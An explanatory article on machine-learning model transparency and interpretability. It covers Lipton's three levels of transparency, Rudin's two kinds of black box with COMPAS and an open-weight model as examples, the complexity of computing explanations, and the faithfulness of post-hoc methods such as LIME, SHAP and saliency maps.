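# Model transparency: who can see how an AI model works, and whether its builders can

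## What does it mean to call a model transparent?

A machine-learning model is transparent when a person can understand how it works. In everyday speech, "transparency" often means only that an organisation has disclosed its documents, code or data. A company can publish every number in a model without anyone being able to follow what the numbers do. It can also keep secret a model simple enough to work through by hand. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton set out the stricter sense in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which distinguishes understanding a model from receiving an explanation of its output afterwards.

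### What a trained model is

In this field, a model is a procedure that turns an input, such as the facts on a loan application, into a prediction, such as the chance that the applicant will default. Most models that make decisions in practice come from supervised learning. As the 2018 magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes it, people collect many pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and a training algorithm uses them to produce a model that can predict the output for a new input. A decision rule then acts on the prediction. For example, a spam filter discards a message when the model's confidence that it is spam passes some threshold.

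Take an invented lender who knows two facts about each applicant: the number of late payments, and debt as a share of income. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. With a weight of 2 on late payments and 5 on the debt ratio, an applicant with three late payments and a debt ratio of 0.4 scores 2 × 3 + 5 × 0.4 = 8, and the lender might refuse anyone above 7. (Logistic regression, a close relative, turns such a sum into a probability between 0 and 1.)

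A decision tree is a branching series of tests. For example, a lender's tree might first test whether an applicant has more than two late payments. If not, the lender approves the loan. If so, the next test is whether the applicant's debt ratio is above 0.3, and if it is, the lender refuses. Each applicant follows a single path from the top of the tree to an answer.

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as the linear model does, and then applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. For the same applicant, a neuron with weights of 2 and −10 would give 2 × 3 − 10 × 0.4 = 2. If the debt ratio were 0.7, the sum would be −1 and the activation zero. One such neuron is easy to follow,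 but stacked layers are harder, because a weight in the third layer multiplies a number that combines first-layer activations, each of which already combines the original inputs. Nobody can read that weight as "points per late payment", the way they can read the 2 in the linear model.

People write only part of any of these models. For a network, engineers choose the architecture (how many neurons and layers there are, and how they connect) and write the training code, but training sets the weights. It usually starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, measures the error, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this very many times. The resulting numbers are the model's parameters. In a tree, training sets the tests and their thresholds. So a programmer who can explain every line of the training code may still have no idea which applicants the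 finished model will reject.

A large language model is also a neural network. It is first trained on examples taken from text, in which the input is a passage and the correct output is the next word or part of a word. Later training adjusts the same weights towards other goals, such as following instructions.

### Two questions under one word

Lipton objected that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the word had no settled meaning, rather than a shared definition nobody had written down, and that the claims therefore had a "quasi-scientific character". The paper particularly challenged the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks (those with many layers) are not, which is true or false depending on which property is meant.

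Lipton grouped the properties and techniques that researchers had proposed under two questions. Transparency concerns the first, "How does the model work?", which can be asked about the whole model, its parts or the procedure that trained it. Post-hoc explanations address the second, "What else can the model tell me?" They give information about a finished model's output or behaviour but need not describe its mechanism. For example, if a program labels a tumour malignant and then displays the most similar tumours from its training data, a doctor learns something useful, but not how the program got from the scan to the label.

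A loan officer who turns someone down can usually give a reason, but that reason is a post-hoc explanation. Nobody has inspected the officer's brain, and Lipton points out that the process that produces a decision may be distinct from the one that produces its justification. The officer is therefore less transparent than the invented linear model above. People sometimes cite the reasons humans give as proof that human decisions are interpretable and machine decisions are not. Anyone who demands transparency from machines on these grounds is judging them by a different standard from the one they apply to humans.

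The 2016 workshop paper says the division between the two questions "is not absolute", a caveat that the magazine version omits where it restates them. Lipton's example is that some post-hoc techniques try to uncover the significance of a model's parameters, which is an aim of transparency. The caveat has since become more important. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a trained network from its weights and activations, is post-hoc in the sense that it starts after training has finished. But its goal is to find out how the network works, and where it succeeds it makes the network more transparent.

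The vocabulary has also changed. Lipton used "interpretability" for both transparency and after-the-fact explanation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a now common usage in which "interpretability" is the extent to which a human can directly understand a model's inner workings, and "explainability" covers secondary methods for models too complex to understand that way. The distinction is roughly the same as Lipton's, and it still organises research. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts building transparency into a language model's architecture with explaining the model afterwards, and warns that many after-the-fact methods give explanations that don't fully match the model's actual computation.

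Researchers now define their terms more often, but they have not agreed on how to tell a good interpretation from a bad one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed measures and reports that "no consensus exists."

### What accuracy leaves out

Developers normally score a supervised model using only its predictions and the known answers for examples they kept out of training. Lipton infers from this that anyone who has the score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score does not measure.

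An employer who automates hiring wants productive staff, and can roughly quantify productivity. The employer also needs the decisions to be ethical and lawful, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* raises the question of how to write a function that measures ethics or legality. Two equally accurate models could differ in whether their decisions rest, directly or indirectly, on race, which bears on whether those decisions are lawful.

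Another is robustness, meaning that the model keeps working when conditions change. Suppose that the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs. An image classifier trained on the collection might learn to label everything orange a basketball. It would score well on held-out photographs from the same collection, but it would mislabel a pumpkin. Someone who could see the rule would spot the problem before the classifier was used on other photographs.

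Conditions can also change because people respond to the model. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. Lipton argues that such gaming may make the score a worse predictor, and a test on old data would not reveal this.

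People affected by a decision may also want an explanation. An applicant refused by a bank may want to know why so they can apply more successfully next time, or so they can show that the bank relied on something false. The second purpose requires much more of an explanation. Lipton suggests that a decision is contestable only if the explanation gives clear reasoning based on claims that could be proved wrong, and the decision can be changed if they are. How to show that an explanation was correct and "not merely appeasing" was an open question in 2016, and little published research on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions.

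Trust is the motive for interpretability that researchers cite most readily, and the hardest to define. If trusting a model only means being confident that it performs well, good test results are enough and interpretability adds nothing. Lipton offers a more demanding definition, in which trust depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. People can expect to lose nothing by handing decisions to a model that errs only where they also err, but there may always be a reason to keep a person watching a model that errs on cases people find easy.

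Not all of these motives call for the same kind of explanation. A display of similar tumours may serve the doctor above well, but the applicant who wants to overturn a refusal needs to know what the refusal actually depended on. Lipton therefore insists that anyone who claims a model is interpretable say which definition they are using. One can show directly that a model meets some form of transparency, but someone who offers a post-hoc explanation should say what it is for and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

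### Two kinds of black box

A model that is not transparent is usually called a "black box", an engineers' term for a device known only by its inputs and outputs. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the term covers two situations. The model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary, so that its owner will not let outsiders examine it, and some models are both.

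COMPAS is a case of secrecy without much complexity. It is a set of scores that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Experts designed it by hand, without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for the violence score from the documentation of its maker, Northpointe. In tidier notation it reads:

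violence score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocation and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

That is a linear model with five terms. The last three are subscales, which Northpointe computes from 9, 12 and 5 questionnaire items respectively. Outsiders don't know the weights (the w's) or the method for turning answers into subscales. If they did, a defence lawyer could check a client's score by hand.

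Calling COMPAS simple needs some qualification. Rudin and colleagues call it complicated because it draws on 137 questionnaire variables, and a typing error in any of them is hard to find. They also have evidence that the published formula is not quite right. They looked at records from Broward County, Florida, for people with no known criminal history before their current arrest, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula were correct, these scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age, but the line bends. They estimate that each additional year lowers the violence score by about 0.2 points up to age 22 and by only 0.025 points after 48. Only the designers could confirm this. A bend in one term would not make the score hard to calculate, but secrecy can let a mistaken description of the formula stand for years.

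Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the reverse case. Moonshot AI released the full weights in November 2026. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open-source model in the world by number of parameters. The article explains that "open source" mostly means open weights when applied to AI models, so anyone may download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Moonshot AI had also released a technical report and key parts of the training infrastructure for Kimi K3, the model from which it developed this one, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Little about the model remains secret, but reading its parameters would not tell a person why it answers a question as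 it does. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* puts their number at 2.8 trillion, which would take nearly 89,000 years to read at one per second.

The two conditions need different remedies. A court order or a change of policy could make COMPAS public. Kimi's weights are already public, and disclosing more would not make them readable. Publishing them still helps, because researchers can examine a published network's parts and experiment on it. Rudin notes that outsiders, by contrast, may be unable even to submit test inputs to a proprietary model. She adds that competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated.

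Rudin's pair of obstacles leaves out a third, which is lack of skill. A bank could print its logistic regression on a single page and give it to every customer, but a customer who had never learned what a regression coefficient is would not understand the model, even though nothing was secret and the bank's analysts understood it fully. Whether a model is transparent therefore depends on what the person looking at it is allowed to see and has learned to read.

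Even people with access to a large neural network and technical training may not be able to understand how it works. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) calls understanding the computation behind these models an "as-yet unmet" grand challenge, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of the simpler processes. We therefore need to ask both to whom a given model is transparent and whether the people who build a neural network can understand what training has put inside it.

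## How is each of the three levels of transparency checked?

Lipton divides transparency into three levels, according to what a person understands: the whole model (simulatability), its separate parts (decomposability), or the procedure that trained it (algorithmic transparency). Lipton does not prescribe a test for any level, but each definition suggests one, and a model can pass one test while failing another.

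### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind its prediction. A tester can give someone the parameters, a pencil and a case they haven't seen, and check whether they reach the model's output within a time limit. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but points out that human cognition is so limited that people can only disagree about the limit by a few orders of magnitude.

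Some neural networks pass easily. Take one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons between the inputs and the output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

If both inputs are 0, both neurons and the network output 0. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, then h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so y = 1. If both inputs are 1, then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so y = 2 − 2 = 0. The network therefore outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Anyone who can do basic arithmetic can check all four possible inputs in a couple of minutes.

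Lipton notes that the total size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the path from its root to a leaf, and suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of one calculation. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but each test halves the number of leaves a case can still reach, so any one case needs only 10 of them (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Doubling the tree to 2,048 leaves would add one test to each path. A loan officer could run an applicant through such a tree in a minute or so and still have little idea how it treats other applicants.

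In a linear model the two measures are the same, because every prediction uses every weight. With 10,000 inputs, one prediction takes 10,000 multiplications, or nearly three hours at one per second, and adding up the results takes about as long again. Lasso regression, a training method that sets many weights to exactly zero, can greatly shorten this. If only 12 weights are nonzero, a prediction needs only 12 multiplications.

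Large language models fail on both measures. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion operations per token. At one operation per second, a single token would take about 630 years, and a 200-token answer would take more than 120,000 years.

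Researchers often count a model's parts instead of testing whether people can follow it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, using structural stand-ins for interpretability such as tree size. It limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of at most six tests, which allows no more than 64 leaves. A person could probably work through a tree that size, but the study did not measure whether people can. Billa and colleagues say they did not try to quantify interpretability itself because there is no accepted objective measure of it.

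### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can understand. The test is to describe every part in plain language and check that the descriptions are true. Lipton's example for one node of a decision tree is "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A linear model with 10,000 well-labelled inputs might pass this test, even though running it by hand would be impractical. A model with only two inputs fails if they are anonymous or so heavily processed that nobody can say what they stand for.

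Writing the descriptions is easier than getting them right. People usually describe a weight in a linear model as the strength of the association between an input and the outcome. But such weights can change with the choice of the other inputs. Lipton points out that the association between flu and vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Invented figures for 2,000 people show how this happens:

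| | Vaccinated | Flu cases among them | Unvaccinated | Flu cases among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Vaccinated people have less flu within each age group but more in the pooled figures, because most of them are old and old people catch flu far more often. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A linear model fitted to these people by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, gives vaccination a weight of +7.2 percentage points if it is the only input. Adding age group as a second input changes that weight to −6, halfway between the differences of −10 among the old and −2 among the young.

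Both weights are correct. The +7.2 describes how flu rates differ between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the data, but a reader who sees "vaccination: +7.2" may well conclude that the vaccine causes flu. An adequate description has to name the other inputs, for example "the difference in flu rate between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same age group". Even that description omits that the difference is five times as large among old people.

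Logistic regression has a similar problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), repeats a warning that the regression's coefficients partly reflect influences the model leaves out. This makes it risky to compare coefficients between models with different variables or between different groups of people.

A neural network with clear inputs can still fail the test on its inner weights. Much of mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to supply the missing descriptions of those weights.

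### Algorithmic transparency

Lipton's third level concerns the learning procedure, not the finished model. The test is whether anyone can prove, before seeing the data, what training will arrive at. Linear regression passes because its squared error, plotted against its weights, forms a bowl, so a procedure that keeps moving downhill in suitably small steps will approach the same lowest point from any start. Lipton suggests that this may give some confidence in a system that must retrain itself on unseen data.

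The weights are guaranteed to be unique only if no input duplicates another or equals a weighted sum of others. Suppose the invented lender accidentally enters the number of late payments twice, under two names. The weight of 2 could then split into 1 and 1, or into 3 and −1, without changing the predictions, so many sets of weights would share the lowest error.

Even very small neural networks fail the test. Swapping the two neurons in the "exactly one of two" network, along with their weights, gives a different list of parameters that computes the same thing. This is harmless, but training can also get stuck. If the random starting weights give both neurons a negative sum for all four inputs, both neurons output 0 every time, and a slight change to any weight doesn't affect the error. Training then leaves the weights unchanged, and the network always outputs 0. With better starting weights,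 a network of the same shape can learn the task. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the methods for training neural networks were demonstrably powerful, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

Passing the test for algorithmic transparency reveals little about the finished model. For example, linear regression on 10,000 inputs with no stated meaning can have a provably unique solution that nobody can run by hand or describe. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

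### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton uses these distinctions to challenge the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. He accepts the claim for algorithmic transparency but argues that its truth at the other two levels depends on the particular model. A linear model with very many inputs may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network, and one with heavily engineered inputs is no longer decomposable.

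If developers keep a linear model small and its inputs plain, it may not be accurate enough. For example, no linear model on x₁ and x₂ can pick out the cases where exactly one of them is 1. Whatever the weights, the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). So if (0, 1) and (1, 0) both score above a threshold, at least one of (0, 0) and (1, 1) must score above it too.

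A person can get round this by adding a third input, the product x₁x₂, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The linear formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ then always gives the right answer. This engineered input is easy to describe because it just means "both", but a real task may need many that are harder to describe. Lipton cites his work with David Kale and Randall Wetzel on medical records with missing measurements. Their linear models could approach the performance of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step, only by sacrificing decomposability.

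This argument refutes the claim that linear models are always more transparent in every sense, but it does not show that deep networks are equally transparent. Lipton credits deep networks with decomposability because their inputs tend to be raw or lightly processed and therefore meaningful. But his definition also covers every parameter and calculation, so all the inner weights of a network that takes in raw data must still be explained. On simulatability, he compares a large linear model with a small network. If both take the same inputs, the linear model needs one multiplication per input, while a network that connects each input to several neurons needs several. Linear models lose their advantage only when they need extra or engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, so the popular claim holds where a plain linear model is accurate enough.

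Lipton also thinks deep networks have a clear advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because people can visualise or cluster the representations the networks learn. These explanations may be useful, but they don't make the networks more transparent.

### Do the levels form a ladder?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three levels as nested, so a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent too. In their account, a small decision tree is simulatable, a larger one is decomposable but not simulatable, and an even larger one with complicated features is only algorithmically transparent.

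Under Lipton's definitions, a simulatable model isn't necessarily decomposable or algorithmically transparent. Anyone can compute 3 × V1 + 5 × V2 without knowing what V1 and V2 stand for, so that model is simulatable but not decomposable. The two-neuron network is also simulatable, but nobody can guarantee that training will find it. A lawyer who had the full COMPAS formula could calculate the result by hand, but experts wrote the formula themselves, so there is no training procedure to prove anything about.

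The claim is easier to defend under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' own definitions. They treat simulatability as something a decomposable model gains when a person can "think and reason about it as a whole", so a simulatable model is decomposable by definition. They also describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output, and anyone who can run a model by hand and reason about it as a whole has that ability. But in the same passage they call linear models transparent because people can understand their error surface, a reason that comes from Lipton and concerns training.

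Later surveys moved further from the original meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) defines algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure a model goes through to generate its output. Its example is the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar stored case and copying its label. The paper still excludes neural networks because training them can only approximate the solution.

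In 2026, Billa and colleagues cited Lipton for the three levels but dropped training entirely from the definition of algorithmic transparency, which they defined as a fully open mathematical process from input to output. They assign each method one main level. They place linear regression, Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency, under decomposability, and nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency.

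The newer definition is hard to apply to neural networks. If the process only has to be open to inspection, the model with 10 billion parameters passes, because anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can inspect every multiplication in it. If a person also has to understand the process, it is unclear what this level adds to simulatability and decomposability. Lipton's version at least covers what will happen when someone trains the model again, which the other two levels do not.

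### Which questions about a model are hard to compute?

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested the popular ranking of models in another way, by working out how much computation it takes to answer certain questions about a model's decisions. The answers are post-hoc explanations, but they have to be exactly true of the model. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if, under standard assumptions, answering it is a provably easier kind of problem for that class.

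In an invented example, a lender gives 5, 3, 2 and 1 points for four yes-or-no facts about an applicant and approves anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant for whom only the first three facts are true scores 10.

- **Minimum change:** how few facts would have to be different to reverse the decision? Only one, since losing the 5-point fact leaves a score of 5.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of facts that guarantees approval, whatever the others are? The 5-point and 3-point facts do so together, and no single fact does.
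- **Counting completions:** if an applicant has the 5-point fact, how many combinations of the other three lead to approval? Seven of the eight, because any further point is enough.

For a linear model, software can answer the first two questions by ranking the facts by their points and working down from the top. This doesn't work for neural networks in general, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. In the "exactly one of two" network, changing just one input always reverses the answer, but changing both never does. Software can fall back on trying combinations of inputs, but 60 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion billion combinations.

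Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, one can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", but nobody knows a polynomial-time method of finding the answer, and most researchers believe there is none. For coNP-complete problems it is the "no" answers that are quick to check. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and #P-complete problems are the counterpart of NP-complete ones for counting. Barceló and colleagues proved the following results for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs:

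| Question | Decision trees | Linear models with a threshold | Multilayer neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

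Every question is easier to answer for trees than for neural networks. The same is true of linear models for every question except counting, and a quick method can still approximate the count for a linear model but not, under standard assumptions, for a network. These results support the popular view that Lipton questioned, though they compare whole classes of models and he was comparing individual ones.

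Some questions are easier to answer for trees, and others for linear models. A person can read off the path that a case followed through a tree, and that path is always a sufficient reason for the result, but it may not be the shortest one. Suppose a tree tests income first and then, on both branches, refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy. The path for a bankrupt applicant includes income, although the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal. Finding the shortest reason in a large tree can be hard because it means searching many branches for overlaps of this kind.

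Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow networks with deep ones. The standard complexity classes don't separate them, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer classification, they showed that when weights have a limited number of digits, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. This result depends on a further unproved assumption.

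All these comparisons depend on conjectures, above all that P ≠ NP, which means that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution. That question was still open in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes another from OpenAI. Many hardness results assumed this hypothesis, but the NP-completeness results in the table did not. The time bound of OpenAI's algorithm still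 grows faster than any polynomial.

Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that existing tools can often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems. A question that is hard for neural networks in general may therefore be easy for a particular one. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation, and do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) goes further and regards a model as uninterpretable if computing an explanation is intractable. That seems too strong, because a person can follow a case through a decision tree no matter how long a computer would need to find the shortest reason for the result.

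Researchers have since applied the approach to other models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers combinations of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers additive models, which sum a separate function of each input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the idea of a sufficient reason, so that fixing the chosen inputs only has to preserve the prediction with some probability, say 95%. For a single decision, finding such a set with no unnecessary inputs is NP-hard, even for a decision tree. If the probability is instead averaged over all the cases in a fixed dataset, the task takes only polynomial time, even for a neural network.

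The difference arises because fixing one more input can never lower the average, although it can lower the probability for an individual case. Software can therefore start with all the inputs fixed and release them one at a time as long as the average stays high enough. Here the type of question matters more than the type of model. But an answer that holds on average across a dataset may be wrong for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them.

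Individual applicants are more likely to want a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change to their details, preferably the smallest, that would have altered the outcome. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the known results and finds that computing the smallest change is hard for combinations of models and for most single models, with decision trees among the exceptions. It also proves that in several settings, under certain assumptions, even getting close to the smallest change is hard. Common methods usually find a change that works but don't guarantee that it is the smallest. A refused applicant could therefore be told to change five things when one would have been enough.

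## What does a post-hoc explanation show, and when does it mislead?

In complexity research, an explanation has to be exactly true of the model. Most post-hoc explanations that people see are approximations, pictures or sentences with no such guarantee, so someone has to test their faithfulness, which is how closely they match what the model did to reach its output.

### Four kinds of explanation

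Lipton sorts post-hoc explanations into text, visualisations, local explanations and examples.

A text explanation gives reasons in words. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model explained the first model's strategy in words. Researchers had trained the second model on explanations from human players, so it produced what a person would probably have said in that situation. Its explanations might sound plausible but not describe why the first model acted as it did.

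Visualisations show what a part of a network responds to, or what information it retains. Researchers at Google altered an image step by step to increase the activations of chosen neurons, and dog faces appeared all over it, probably because the training pictures included many animals. Others reconstructed a photograph in good detail from activations deep inside a network. This shows that the information was still present at that depth, but later layers may not have used it.

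A program can explain a network's output by example, as in the display of similar tumours. It compares the network's inner activations for a new case with those for stored cases and picks the closest matches. Doctors similarly cite case studies to support a treatment. The display shows a doctor which cases the network represents alike, but not how they are alike.

A local explanation reports which inputs mattered to the output in a single case. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one, and much of the evidence about faithfulness concerns these methods.

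### Explaining one case at a time

The simplest local method is the gradient. For each input, it gives the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes very slightly. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and one kind of saliency map is a picture that highlights the pixels with the largest gradients.

If a model multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁ · x₂, a tiny increase in x₁ changes the output by x₂ times as much, and vice versa, so the gradient is (x₂, x₁). At the point (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 3), which makes x₂ look three times as important as x₁. At (1, 3) it is (3, 1), and x₁ looks more important. Both gradients are correct, but neither shows that the model multiplies. Someone who knew only the output and gradient at (3, 1) might guess the formula x₁ + 3x₂ − 3, which works very close to that point but gives 7 at (1, 3), where the true output is 3. Lipton makes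 the same point about images, where changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around one case, and only requires the ability to run the large model. It works as follows:

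1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph. Mark each part 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random.
3. Run the large model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the 1s and 0s, using no more than a fixed number of parts. Its weights are the explanation.

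In symbols, the explanation of case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the large model and g is a candidate from G, a family of simple models. "Argmin" means the candidate that makes the bracket smallest. Each altered copy is z, and z′ is its list of 1s and 0s. The sum L measures how badly g imitates f, and the weight πₓ(z) makes errors on close copies count most. This weight equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original, x, and σ controls how fast the weight falls as D grows. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For text, it rules out any explanation with more than K words.

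Suppose we apply LIME to the multiplying model at (3, 1) and count an absent input as 0. There are only four possible copies. The model outputs 3 when both inputs are present and 0 for the other three. If all four count equally, the best fit gives each input a weight of 1. This explanation predicts 2 for the original case, where the model gives 3, and 1 when only one input is present, where the model gives 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing users the result.

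Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most 10 inputs for any case, so they knew which inputs mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. However, a person could have read these models without LIME, and nobody has a similar list of the inputs that matter to a large network. Ribeiro and colleagues also consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME's fitting and warns users not to overlook them.

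Another popular approach uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, a set of one or more reference cases. The calculation switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, measures how much each switch changes the output, and averages the results over every possible order. The widely used SHAP method approximates these values. For the multiplying model at (3, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a credit of 1.5. With a baseline of (1, 1), x₁ gets a credit of 2 and x₂ gets nothing, because x₂ already has its baseline value. The gradient at the same point is three times as large for x₂ as for x₁.

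### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

A saliency map that highlights a bird seems to show that the network used that part of the image to recognise the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. After the last stage, nothing the network had learned was left, so a map that reflected its learning should have changed completely.

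Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last layer that scans the image for patterns. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change however many layers were randomized. Neither did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM.

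Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the input, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the actual one. A viewer could still make out the bird in the maps after several stages of randomisation, but the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once when the comparison included positive and negative signs. Adebayo and colleagues explain that both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the maps.

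In a second test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, because the labels carried no information about what a handwritten 0 looks like. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The paper compares this with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The detector's pictures look much like some saliency maps, and a person who expects the network to rely on the bird can easily take an outline of the bird as confirmation.

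*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of randomising a model depend on the task. It used constructed images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network differed from those for a random one. Failing the 2018 test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence in a method's favour, since the method only has to respond to the weights in some way. The gradient, for example, passes but doesn't reveal that f multiplies.

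### When explanations conflict

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often local explanation methods contradict each other. They applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several based on gradients, to models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS scores from seven facts about a defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked these facts in roughly opposite orders of importance for multiple defendants (a negative rank correlation). Another model sorted news sentences by topic. When the researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, two methods usually put less than a tenth of them in the same position.

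Agreement between explanation methods varied greatly with the setting. On photographs divided into patches, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image.

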